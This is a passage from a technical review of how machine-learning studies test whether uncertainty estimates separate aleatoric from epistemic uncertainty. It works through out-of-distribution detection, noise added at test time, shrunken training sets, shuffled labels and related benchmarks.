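3. In each bin, they kept equal numbers of red and white wines, chosen at random where there were too many of one color.
4. They repeated the detection test on the wines that remained, on average 134 of each color.

The rankings no longer agreed, whichever of three definitions of epistemic uncertainty the main benchmark used. W was 0.64 (a Spearman correlation of 0.28) when the benchmark used a method's expected avoidable error over all the functions that were plausible given the training data. It was 0.49 (−0.02) for the spread of those functions, and 0.53 (0.06) for the method's error against the one function that had generated the data.

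The table gives the AUROCs. VLGP, one of the two best methods in the main benchmark, is based on Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function as random and make their most certain predictions near the training data. "True uncertainty" is the spread of the plausible functions, in the tasks where the researchers could calculate it exactly.

| Score | All wines | Matched wines |
|---|---|---|
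| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| VLGP's epistemic estimate | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Deep ensemble's epistemic estimate | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| True uncertainty | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained on both colors | 0.997 | 0.954 |

On the matched wines, even the true uncertainty was a poor detector, with an AUROC of 0.643. A classifier trained on examples of both colors still recognized the red wines easily, with an AUROC of 0.954. The red wines had combinations of properties that were unusual for white wines, especially low sulfur dioxide together with high acidity and a high pH, but the true uncertainty was only 1.36 times as high on them. A method that detected the red wines as well as the classifier did would have to rank the wines differently from the true uncertainty, so it would be a worse estimate of that uncertainty even though it was a better detector.

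Among white wines, after removing the effect of distance, VLGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the true uncertainty, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble's. But the matched test also revealed a real error in VLGP's estimates. They were only 5% higher on the matched red wines than on the white ones, although the true uncertainty was 36% higher. The ensemble's estimates were closer, at 49% higher. This error partly explains VLGP's low AUROC, and VLGP's high rank in the main benchmark did not reveal it.

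The experiment covers only one change of data and has few matched examples, as Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge. The methods predicted a quantity, so red wine was a new kind of input and not a missing label. The experiment is still useful evidence about withheld classes, because the density ratio doesn't depend on what a model predicts. Similarly, a new fault could be easy to recognize from a combination of readings that barely affects the classifier's uncertainty.

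### When detection is the goal

An engineer who wants a warning about unknown faults has good reason to measure detection directly. Wizgall and colleagues accept that a proxy task is the right test when success at that task is the purpose. The detection rates in the study by Jalayer and colleagues are relevant here, apart from the problems with the data, because they estimate how often a model would send a new fault to an expert. The expert doesn't need to know whether the model's score measures epistemic uncertainty.

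Even then, success with one unknown fault may not carry over to another, because which score works best depends on the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found that the feature directions that best detected one set of images made detection worse on others. Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs has a similar limit. They trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and an "other" class of cups and skyscrapers. It correctly treated bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A classifier trained with a few examples of odd recordings might likewise detect only faults that resemble them.

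Valdenegro-Toro (2026) also defends the link between unfamiliar inputs and epistemic uncertainty, though not as a strict rule. The university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* list higher uncertainty outside the training set among the properties that an epistemic estimate should have, because a model is basically guessing there and will almost certainly fail, so a user needs a warning. In a counterexample from the notes, a dropout network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing had low entropy on some of the clothing and high entropy on some of the digits.

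Current benchmarks also keep OOD detection as a test. Hofman and colleagues include it among the three standard tasks in their comparison and describe it as a common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that an input from a distribution the model has never encountered is the clearest case of ignorance. But they report each task separately, and the results differ. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where a model declines to answer when it is most uncertain, but several other methods clearly beat it at detecting far OOD images. Jakub Paplhám and Eyke Hüllermeier worked on both this benchmark and the paper that found the weak correlations. The two papers are compatible as long as nobody treats a method's OOD detection rank as a general grade for its epistemic estimates.

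When the new inputs in the wine data were far from the training data, no epistemic estimate detected them better than a simple distance did. Tests with withheld classes could therefore include a distance as a baseline, since it is easy to compute. If an experimenter reported the Mahalanobis distance of the withheld bearing faults next to an ensemble's score, readers could tell whether the ensemble detected the faults better than the distance did. If both detected nearly all the faults, the test would show that the faults were easy to detect, but it would be weak evidence that the ensemble had measured epistemic uncertainty.

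## Is noise added only at test time aleatoric?

Jalayer and colleagues used noisy recordings to represent aleatoric uncertainty, but trained their models on clean ones, so the noise was missing from the training data, just as a withheld class would be. Adding similar noise to the training recordings and retraining the models would probably make them more accurate on noisy recordings, or at least less overconfident. Some of the uncertainty about these recordings is therefore epistemic by definition, because better training data would reduce it.

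Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, classify a change in conditions between training and testing as epistemic. They call it "domain shift" and list it with three other kinds of epistemic uncertainty: random differences between training runs, the effect of limited data, and the limits of the chosen family of models. In their view, domain shift is epistemic because the doubt is about whether what the model learned still applies. Data from the new conditions could settle that, but more data from the old ones would not.

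The reply is that noise also destroys information about the label, as the truck did when it shook the motor's sensor, and no amount of training on noisy recordings would restore it. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of measuring a table with a ruler, where each measurement contains some error no matter how often one repeats it. *Deeply Uncertain* (Caldeira and Nord, 2020), which compares uncertainty methods on simulated physics data, defines aleatoric uncertainty as the kind that originates in corrupted inputs, with detector noise as an example.

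Both arguments are right, because they are about different parts of the error. In a simple enough case, one can calculate the two parts.

### An example with one reading

Suppose a classifier has to decide from a single vibration reading x whether a bearing is healthy or worn, and the two classes are equally likely. Readings are normally distributed with a mean of −1 for healthy bearings and +1 for worn ones, and both classes have a standard deviation of 0.5 (a variance of 0.25). The best rule is to predict "worn" whenever x is positive. This rule fails only when a reading is more than two standard deviations from its class mean, toward the other class, so the lowest possible error is 2.3%.

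For two such classes with variance v, the log-odds of "worn" are 2x/v. A classifier trained on enough clean readings learns this relation with v = 0.25, which gives log-odds of 8x.

Interference then adds noise with mean zero and variance 0.75. The variances add up to 1, so each class mean is now only one standard deviation from the boundary, and the lowest possible error rises to 15.9%. The correct log-odds fall to 2x, but the classifier still uses 8x. For a noisy reading of x = 0.5, this makes a large difference:

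| | Classifier trained on clean readings | Correct for noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of "worn" | 4 | 1 |
| Probability of "worn" | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| Entropy | 0.13 bits | 0.84 bits |
| Expected log loss | 1.58 bits | 0.84 bits |

The classifier's regret is 1.58 − 0.84 = 0.74 bits, which training on noisy readings would remove. The other 0.84 bits would remain for any classifier that has only this reading.

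The averages over all readings show the same split:

| Readings | Training data | Error rate | Log loss | Average entropy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 2.3% | 0.09 bits | 0.09 bits |
| Noisy | Clean | 15.9% | 1.03 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Noisy | Noisy | 15.9% | 0.51 bits | 0.51 bits |

On noisy readings, the classifier trained on clean data has a log loss slightly above 1 bit, which is the loss from always answering 50%. Of the increase caused by the noise, a little over 0.4 bits comes from lost information and about 0.5 bits is avoidable. The noise therefore raised aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by similar amounts.

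The usual estimates would capture little of this. With enough clean training data, every member of an ensemble would learn log-odds of 8x and assign a probability of 98.2% at x = 0.5. The mutual information would be zero, although the regret is 0.74 bits, and the average entropy would be 0.13 bits instead of 0.84. An ensemble of large neural networks might do better, because clean data do not fully determine how the networks respond to noise, so they could disagree.

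The average entropy rises with the noise, from 0.09 to 0.14 bits, even though the classifier was trained without the added noise. This happens because the noise moves more readings close to zero, where the classifier's predictions were already uncertain. A rising aleatoric estimate is therefore weak evidence that it measures the effect of the noise. Here the correct average is 0.51 bits, more than three times the estimate.

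The split also depends on the loss. Zero-mean noise leaves the best boundary at x = 0, so the classifiers trained on clean and noisy readings always choose the same class. If the loss counts only wrong answers, the regret is zero and all of the added error is aleatoric.

Suppose a constant offset instead raises every reading by 0.87, which has the same power as the noise. The classifier trained on clean data then misclassifies 19.7% of them. Moving the boundary up by 0.87 would bring the error rate back to 2.3%, so all of the added error is epistemic. Uncentered Rayleigh and Weibull noise combine scatter with an offset, so the same signal-to-noise ratio can correspond to different mixtures of the two uncertainties.

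Something similar happens with real images. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), moving handwritten digits three pixels to the right reduced one method's accuracy to 59.7%, although a person could read them as easily as before. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1, left accuracy at 90.3%. The method's epistemic score detected the moved digits with an AUROC of 0.875 and the noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.788. The paper warns that these tests do not measure the true value of either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

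### Experiments with noise in testing, in training or in both

Older experiments added noise at different points, which affects what their results mean. Reinhold, He and colleagues (2020) added it only to the test data in *Validating Uncertainty in Medical Image Translation*. They trained a network on brain scans from 45 people to predict an MRI scan from a CT scan. The network predicted a value and a variance for each voxel (a 3D pixel). They made 50 predictions per scan with dropout, then used the average variance as the aleatoric estimate and the spread of the values as the epistemic estimate.

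Reinhold and colleagues then added zero-mean Gaussian noise, with standard deviations from 10 to 50, to the CT scans of five other people. The network's aleatoric estimate rose with the noise. It rose faster inside the brain than over the whole image, because its estimate for the empty background stayed low at every noise level. They concluded that the network captured aleatoric uncertainty as defined.

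That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The experiment had no true value to compare with the estimate, and the researchers did not report how the epistemic estimate responded to the noise. They tested that estimate separately, by varying the number of people in the training data from 3 to 45. However, they describe the original CT scans as very noisy, so the network could have learned from the training data that grainy areas are harder to predict.

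They also blanked out a cube 40 voxels wide in some test scans to test epistemic uncertainty. But the cube, like the added noise, was absent from the training data and hid information about the brain, so the two changes belong in the same category by either criterion.

*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett et al., 2022) included noise in both training and testing. The researchers generated small images of a bright spot against a noisy background and trained a Bayesian network to estimate the spot's amplitude. The 15,000 training images had noise levels from 1 to 2048 on the generator's scale, and the researchers tested the network at nine levels across that range. The aleatoric estimate generally rose with the noise, but it was unexpectedly high at the lowest level. The epistemic estimate stayed roughly constant. The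 researchers suggest that images with almost no noise are so alike that if the estimate for one is unusually high, the estimates for many others will be high too.

This is how the estimates should behave if noise represents aleatoric uncertainty. Ancell and colleagues expected the flat epistemic estimate because the network had trained on every noise level in the test. Elsewhere in the same paper, they corrupted test images with salt-and-pepper noise, which the training data did not contain, and treated the results as OOD. The epistemic estimate separated these images from ordinary ones more clearly as the share of corrupted pixels grew. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments used different kinds of noise and the salt-and-pepper test covered only the epistemic estimate. Still, they treat noise as aleatoric when the network has trained on it and as a sign of epistemic uncertainty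 when it has not.

Noise in the training data is not enough if its strength hardly varies. Caldeira and Nord showed this with a simulated pendulum, which students use to measure gravity with the formula

g = 4π²L/T²,

where L is the pendulum's length and T is the time per swing. Each example included one measurement of the length and ten of the time. The noise in the ten times varied from example to example, so a network could in principle judge it from how much they differed. The researchers could also calculate the resulting uncertainty in g. With 5% noise in each time, for instance, the average of ten is uncertain by about 1.6%. Because g depends on the square of the time, it is uncertain by about 3.2%, leaving aside the noise in the length.

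They trained deep ensembles, Bayesian networks and a form of dropout that learns its own dropout rates, each with 90,000 examples. The table gives the correlation between the aleatoric estimates and the calculated uncertainty, averaged over six runs:

| Noise in the training data | Deep ensemble | Dropout | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 1% to 10% | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.01 |
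| 1% to 20% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

With the narrowest range, all three methods gave every example about the same relative uncertainty. They had learned the average noise in the training data but not which examples were noisy. Caldeira and Nord point out that such a model can still do very well on common calibration checks, which compare predicted and actual errors over a whole dataset. They advise checking whether the aleatoric estimate varies between examples and, if it does not, adding noisier examples to the training data.

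A network trained on clean recordings has been exposed to almost the narrowest possible range of noise levels, so it has had little opportunity to learn what a noisy recording looks like or how much less reliable its label is.

Even a wide range of noise levels does not guarantee an accurate estimate. *DeepUQ* (2024) trained deep ensembles and evidential networks at three noise levels and compared their aleatoric estimates with the known true values. Both methods' estimates rose with the noise but did not consistently match those values. They were least accurate for two-dimensional data with strong noise in the inputs.

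### How recent papers classify unseen noise

Some recent papers still treat noise added to test inputs as aleatoric. *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) added Gaussian noise at seven strengths and took the rising estimates as confirmation that its method attributes aleatoric uncertainty correctly. *UDF-GMA* (2025), a paper on automated assessment of infants' movements, did much the same with one randomly chosen sequence of body poses.

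*Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction* (2024) provides somewhat better evidence because it compared aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Input noise shifted the evidential network's aleatoric estimate about ten times as much as its epistemic one. A deep ensemble's uncertainty shifted about as much as the aleatoric estimate, but Monte Carlo dropout's shifted about as little as the epistemic one. Researchers commonly interpret both ensemble and dropout uncertainty as epistemic, so whether noise appears to affect epistemic uncertainty could depend on the method.

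Other papers treat altered inputs as OOD and check whether the epistemic estimate responds. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) disturbed the inputs of networks that correct gyroscope readings. Both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose, but the epistemic estimate, measured by disagreement within the ensemble, separated normal from disturbed conditions more clearly.

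*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) found a much smaller difference with photographs of faces. The epistemic estimate detected corrupted photographs with an average AUROC of 0.599, against 0.587 for the aleatoric estimate. The aleatoric estimate was better at detecting photographs whose emotion people disagreed about, at 0.897 against 0.861. This suggests that the two estimates respond to somewhat different things, but the scores for corruption are too close to show whether it should be classed as aleatoric or epistemic.

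*GEM-FI* (2026) classifies image corruptions both ways. It describes them as a distribution shift that preserves the class, then uses the aleatoric estimate to detect them.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose a third category, "domain uncertainty", for whether an input resembles the training data. They would estimate how common such inputs are and combine this with the prediction. Noise absent from training would then raise domain uncertainty, whatever its effect on the other two. The epistemic estimate would no longer be needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, which it often does badly. But they acknowledge that densities are hard to estimate for complex data such as images, and that their combined measure does not identify the source of the uncertainty. An engineer would still not know whether training on noisy recordings would help.

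### Why noise can count as distribution shift

Image-recognition benchmarks have a different purpose, so they treat errors caused by the same kind of noise as failures that a better model could avoid. ImageNet-C alters 50,000 ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, fog, frost and other corruptions, each at five severities. A noisy photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", and the benchmark measures how much accuracy a model loses.

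*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposes adapting models to a batch of unlabeled photographs with the same corruption before classifying them. Any error this removes was avoidable and therefore epistemic.

Covariate shift, in the strict sense, means that the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same, as *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) explains. Adding noise can change that relation even if every input keeps its original label. In the example with one reading, every bearing keeps its label, but the correct probability of "worn" at x = 0.5 falls from 98.2% to 73.1%, because a reading of 0.5 from a noisy sensor is weaker evidence of wear than the same reading without noise.

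With photographs or long recordings, noise may be closer to a true covariate shift. A very noisy photograph looks unlike any clean one, so a single relation between photographs and labels can cover both. Wizgall and colleagues use a compatible definition in their benchmark, where aleatoric uncertainty is a function of the input that stays the same when they leave part of the input range out of the training data. By that definition, a photograph too noisy to recognize has high aleatoric uncertainty whatever the model trained on. If the training data contained no such photographs, epistemic uncertainty can also be high.

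The assumption that corruption preserves the label also fails when the corruption is too strong. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because the damage often hides the object. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses corrupted inputs to generate wrong labels and finds that strong noise often increases the share of CIFAR-10 images labeled "frog". Slight noise is therefore a better example of avoidable error than strong noise, which can remove the information any model would need.

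### What "irreducible" holds fixed

The ruler example assumes one measurement at a time. The noise in a single reading is irreducible only as long as the classifier has no other input. Suppose the classifier receives three readings from the same bearing, each with its own independent noise. Averaging them cuts the variance of the noise from 0.75 to 0.25, and the lowest possible error falls from 15.9% to 7.9%. With unlimited readings it would return to 2.3%, the error due to differences between the bearings themselves.

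*Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a school of thought that defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that no possible model could remove because the inputs lack the necessary features.

The correct probability also depends on whether the classifier knows that a reading is noisy. Suppose that 20% of readings are noisy, as in the bearing tests, and the classifier cannot tell which. At x = 0.5, the correct probability of "worn" is then 93.3%, with an entropy of 0.36 bits. If a second input marks this reading as noisy, the correct probability falls to 73.1% and the entropy rises to 0.84 bits. The second input lowers uncertainty on average but raises it for this reading, which is consistent with a remark by Heiss and colleagues that additional measurements can increase aleatoric uncertainty for particular subgroups. The bearing models might not need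 a second input, because they may be able to infer the noise level from a burst of 512 readings, but they would have to learn what a noisy burst looks like.

Whether uncertainty is reducible also depends on which training data one may collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with an example that has two conditions. All the training data come from the first condition, where the labels are coin flips. In the second condition, the label is always the same, but the training data contain no information about which label it is. By the usual measure, mutual information, the uncertainty in the second condition is entirely epistemic. It stays at 1 bit no matter how many examples come from the first condition, but a single example from the second reduces it to zero.

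Unseen noise can be similar, in that more clean recordings may not teach a model how to interpret noisy ones, but recordings from the factory could. Young also considers training data in which a small share of the examples come from the second condition, and finds that the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. If one recording in a thousand is noisy, an engineer who waits for noise to occur by chance may need about a thousand times as many recordings as one who seeks out noisy conditions. If the engineer already knows what the noise is like, adding it to clean recordings may be enough.

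*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts requires specifying the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. A study that adds noise only at test time should therefore state whether the user can train on noisy data. If so, the effect of the noise is partly epistemic; otherwise, all of it is irreducible for that user.

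For the bearing models, an experimenter could estimate the two parts by training a second copy of De2 on recordings with noise and testing both copies on the same noisy bursts. Any reduction in log loss with the second copy would be avoidable error, and therefore epistemic. The second copy's loss would be an upper limit on the aleatoric part, since that copy would also be imperfect.

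## Can one uncertainty be changed while the other stays fixed?

Halving the training set leaves the model with less knowledge but doesn't make any test input more ambiguous, so after retraining, the epistemic estimate should be higher and the aleatoric estimate about the same. Giving some examples random labels instead makes the labels less predictable, so only the aleatoric estimate should rise. These changes avoid a problem with withheld classes and noisy test inputs, which can differ from ordinary inputs in both kinds of uncertainty.

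De Jong and colleagues set two requirements for such tests. Consistency means that each estimate changes with its own kind of uncertainty, and orthogonality means that it does not change with the other kind. Both are needed, because a method could report total uncertainty as both estimates and still be consistent.

### Less data and shuffled labels

They used the same four datasets and four methods as in their withheld-class experiment. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the training data. Networks with fewer examples made more passes through them, so all the networks trained for about the same number of steps. Otherwise, networks with little data can be undertrained. In a trial on a small artificial dataset, undertrained networks learned too simple a boundary between the classes and gave higher estimates of aleatoric uncertainty.

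To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels in the training and test data. They chose labels because it is unclear whether noise in the inputs makes the label less predictable, which is aleatoric, or only makes the relation between input and label harder to learn, which is epistemic. They also decided against corrupting only the test inputs, because a network may have learned from its training photographs that compression artifacts make a label less certain. A rise in its aleatoric estimate would then be correct.

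For each experiment, they calculated the correlation between the average estimate and the error rate. A correlation of 1 means that the estimate rises in step with the error rate, and −1 means that it falls as the error rate rises. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with the entropy split:

| Method | Less data: aleatoric (ideal 0) | Less data: epistemic (ideal 1) | Shuffled labels: aleatoric (ideal 1) | Shuffled labels: epistemic (ideal 0) |
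|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | −0.88 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| DropConnect | −0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Flipout | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.90 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The epistemic estimates rose as the training set shrank, as they should. But with every method except Flipout, the aleatoric estimate fell, so the photographs seemed less ambiguous with less data. This is probably because a network can memorize a small training set and then make confident predictions on everything. The sampled networks disagree, which raises the epistemic estimate, but each one's predictions have low entropy, which lowers the aleatoric estimate.

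Shuffling the labels raised the aleatoric estimates of all four methods, but it also raised the epistemic estimates, though less consistently. On the brain recordings, the epistemic estimates had correlations above 0.9 with the label noise. On the wine data, dropout's epistemic estimate fell as the noise increased (correlation −0.87), while those of the other three methods rose. The fall could be explained by the upper limit on entropy, because a higher aleatoric estimate lowers the maximum possible epistemic estimate.

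Whether shuffling labels should leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged is debatable. Suppose a model has to learn the probability of "worn" from 100 identical recordings. If 90 of them have that label, the model's estimate is 0.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If shuffling reduces the number to 50, the model has a less precise estimate of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. But the mutual information is about 0.007 bits in both cases, because log loss penalizes a small error in the probability less at 0.5 than at 0.9. At least in this simple case, epistemic uncertainty should stay level when measured by the entropy split, but not when measured by the spread of the probabilities.

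### A single score for both experiments

De Jong and colleagues combine the four correlations into the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error:

UDE = ¼ × ( |ρ(a, A) − 1| + |ρ(e, E) − 1| + |ρ(a, E)| + |ρ(e, A)| ).

Here a and e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, A is the error rate as the labels are shuffled, and E is the error rate as the training set shrinks. The first two terms measure failures of consistency, and the last two measure failures of orthogonality. For the deep ensemble on pictures of clothing, the terms are 0.009, 0.004, 0.763 and 0.561. The reported error is 0.334, so the score is the average of the terms, not their sum of 1.337.

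A perfect method scores 0, but 0.5 is the more useful comparison. A method scores 0.5 if it reports total uncertainty for both estimates and that total follows the error rate perfectly, which gives terms of 0, 0, 1 and 1. A method whose two estimates are unrelated to anything also scores 0.5, with terms of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Clothing | Wine | Brain recordings | Average, entropy split | Average, Gaussian split |
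|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 0.608 | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.331 | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.448 | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The results for the individual datasets use the entropy split. Its averages are all below 0.5, most of them only slightly, while the Gaussian split's averages are all above 0.5. This reverses the order from the withheld-class experiment, where the Gaussian split did slightly better.

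Flipout has the lowest average, although de Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) also ranked ensembles first and reported that Flipout produced zero epistemic uncertainty. The two results for Flipout may be compatible, because a correlation does not depend on the scale of the estimates. An epistemic estimate that rises from 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits can score as well as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2.

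The best single result, an error of 0.248, is for a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic estimate followed the size of the training set and hardly responded to shuffled labels (a correlation of 0.015). Its aleatoric estimate followed the shuffled labels but also correlated strongly with the size of the training set (0.947 in absolute value), which accounts for nearly all of the error. A user of this ensemble would have reason to trust the epistemic estimate but couldn't assume that a change in the aleatoric estimate came from ambiguous data.

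Pretraining can undo even this partial success. De Jong and colleagues built an ensemble by fine-tuning three copies of an ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's error was 0.545, both unwanted correlations were above 0.9, and its epistemic estimates were very small, probably because the copies started from the same weights and so made similar predictions.

The score also depends only on averages over a whole test set, so a method could do well on it and still assign the wrong kind of uncertainty to individual inputs. De Jong and colleagues show such an error with two artificial classes that overlap increasingly toward the right. A dropout network's epistemic estimate was high to the left of the training data but low to the right, although there were no data on either side. The aleatoric estimate was already high on the right, so the ceiling again limited the epistemic one.

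### The same changes with different networks

Wimmer and colleagues also varied the share of the CIFAR-10 training data from 1% to 100%, and their aleatoric estimates moved in the opposite direction. These are the results for their deep ensemble, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Share of training data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.710 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.443 | 0.332 |
| 10% | 0.155 | 0.152 |
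| 100% | 0.048 | 0.071 |

When the ensemble was trained on 1% of the data, three quarters of its estimated uncertainty was aleatoric, meaning inherent in the photographs, but almost all of it disappeared with more data. The epistemic estimate was lower at 1% than at 2%, although less training data should make it higher.

The training schedule may explain the disagreement with de Jong and colleagues. Wimmer and colleagues stopped training when the loss on a tenth of the training data no longer improved. With 1% of the data, that tenth is only about 50 photographs, so training could easily stop too early. De Jong and colleagues warn against this stopping rule and found that undertrained networks overestimate aleatoric uncertainty. However, the two studies also used networks of different sizes, and nobody has compared the two schedules on the same network. Either way, the true ambiguity of the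 photographs was constant, so both sets of aleatoric estimates were wrong for at least some training sizes.

In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, a Laplace approximation on handwritten digits came closest to the result they expected. Its epistemic estimate fell from 0.766 to 0.072 as the training set grew, while its aleatoric estimate stayed below 0.07.

Wimmer and colleagues then made the data noisier by lowering the resolution of the digits and photographs, moving the classes of an artificial dataset closer together, and randomly changing the labels of 1% to 75% of that dataset's examples. They expected the aleatoric estimate to rise, and they expected the epistemic estimate to rise somewhat too because noisy data make the boundaries between classes more complicated. They therefore found a flat epistemic estimate suspicious, though de Jong and colleagues would count it as a success.

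At a tenth of the original resolution, a digit is a grid of three by three pixels. The supplement by Wimmer and colleagues gives these estimates for the digits:

| Method and resolution | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, full | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Deep ensemble, one tenth | 0.529 | 0.012 |
| Laplace approximation, full | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| Laplace approximation, one tenth | 0.386 | 0.313 |

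The ensemble's low epistemic estimate may well be correct, because nine pixels contain little to learn and tens of thousands of training images should be enough to learn it. On photographs, the ensemble's epistemic estimate rose from 0.068 at full resolution to 0.114 at a tenth of the resolution, then fell to 0.039 at a twentieth, where the aleatoric estimate reached 0.704. An experimenter who tested only the full and one-twentieth resolutions would conclude that noise lowers epistemic uncertainty.

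The artificial dataset had two measurements per example and four classes. When the classes overlapped more, only the aleatoric estimate rose for an ensemble of small neural networks, while both estimates rose for a random forest. With random labels, the networks' epistemic estimate stayed close to zero and the forest's rose slightly. The forest's aleatoric estimate was too low, remaining moderate even when three quarters of the examples had random labels. Both methods used the same data, so the differences come from the methods.

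### A dataset with adjustable uncertainty

*LUMA* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024) provides a ready-made dataset for experiments of this kind. It covers 50 classes with images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, audio recordings of people saying the class names, and short texts about the classes written by a language model. Models train on 42 classes, each with 500 training and 100 test examples, and the other eight serve as unseen classes. The dataset comes with baseline models that use dropout, a deep ensemble, or a method designed for cases where the types of data conflict.

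An accompanying program lets the experimenter separately adjust unseen classes, input noise, wrong labels and the diversity of the training data. The audio noise consists of real background sounds at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. The texts can have typing errors or words replaced by their opposites, and the images can have any of fifteen corruptions, such as blur or fog. Bezirganyan and colleagues expect input noise to affect both uncertainties, so they don't treat it as purely aleatoric.

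Reduced diversity is an alternative to a smaller training set. The number of examples stays the same, but the program favors typical ones. It measures each example's distance d from the center of its class, using features from a pretrained network, and selects examples with a probability proportional to

1 / dᵏ.

With k = 0, every example is equally likely, while with k = 2, an example twice as far from the center is a quarter as likely. A model trained on the k = 2 data learns little about unusual members of each class, so its epistemic uncertainty about them should be higher.

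However, raising k may also change aleatoric uncertainty. In Bezirganyan and colleagues' plots, a higher k also separates the classes more. It probably removes examples that lie between two classes, and a model that rarely trains on ambiguous examples could overestimate how predictable labels are.

The same percentage of wrong labels can also represent very different amounts of aleatoric uncertainty, depending on how the wrong labels are chosen. Bezirganyan and colleagues switch labels to the closest class, while de Jong and colleagues shuffle them. If 20% of one class's examples have a wrong label and all of these name the same class, the label has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other 41 classes, the entropy is 1.79 bits.

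### Wrong labels in a prompt

Label noise is harder to classify as epistemic or aleatoric when a model learns from examples in its prompt. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on small arithmetic tasks. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and the answer to inputs x and y is the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 7, a = 2 and b = 3, the inputs x = 4 and y = 1 give 11, which leaves a remainder of 4. The model has to infer the rule from several solved examples before it answers a new question.

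At test time, Qchohi and Rossi replaced a growing share of the answers in the examples with random numbers. Accuracy fell, and both uncertainty estimates rose. The rise in both estimates slightly surprised them, because they thought one might expect mainly the epistemic one to increase. The epistemic estimate rose more with a Laplace approximation than with IVON, a method that learns the uncertainty of the weights during training.

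That expectation makes sense if the prompt counts as training data. Anyone who knows a and b can answer the final question with certainty, and more correct examples would reveal them. But the epistemic estimate covers only uncertainty about the network's weights. Even if the weights were known, a misleading prompt would leave a and b uncertain, and the entropy split counts that uncertainty as aleatoric. This would also explain another of their results, that adding correct examples to the prompt lowered the aleatoric estimate, which should not happen if that estimate measures only irreducible uncertainty.

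### Does a high correlation mean that separation has failed?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used a simpler test that requires no change to the data. They checked whether a model's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rank the same images differently. With the entropy split, the rank correlations between the two estimates were between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the two estimates capture much the same thing and that none of the methods separates the two uncertainties.

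Aleatoric and epistemic estimates can be highly correlated across images even if only one of them responds to more training data. Suppose the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are 0.10 and 0.02 for a clear image, and 0.60 and 0.12 for an ambiguous one. Doubling the training data might halve both epistemic estimates and leave the aleatoric ones unchanged. Both kinds of estimate would still be higher for the ambiguous image, though only the epistemic ones would have changed. This is how an ensemble could have highly correlated estimates and still pass most of de Jong and colleagues' tests.

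Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models have more epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous ones, and some correlation between the two uncertainties is unavoidable. They put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, based on the correlation between human disagreement about labels and the models' epistemic estimates. But this figure could be too low, because errors in the epistemic estimates would weaken the measured correlation.

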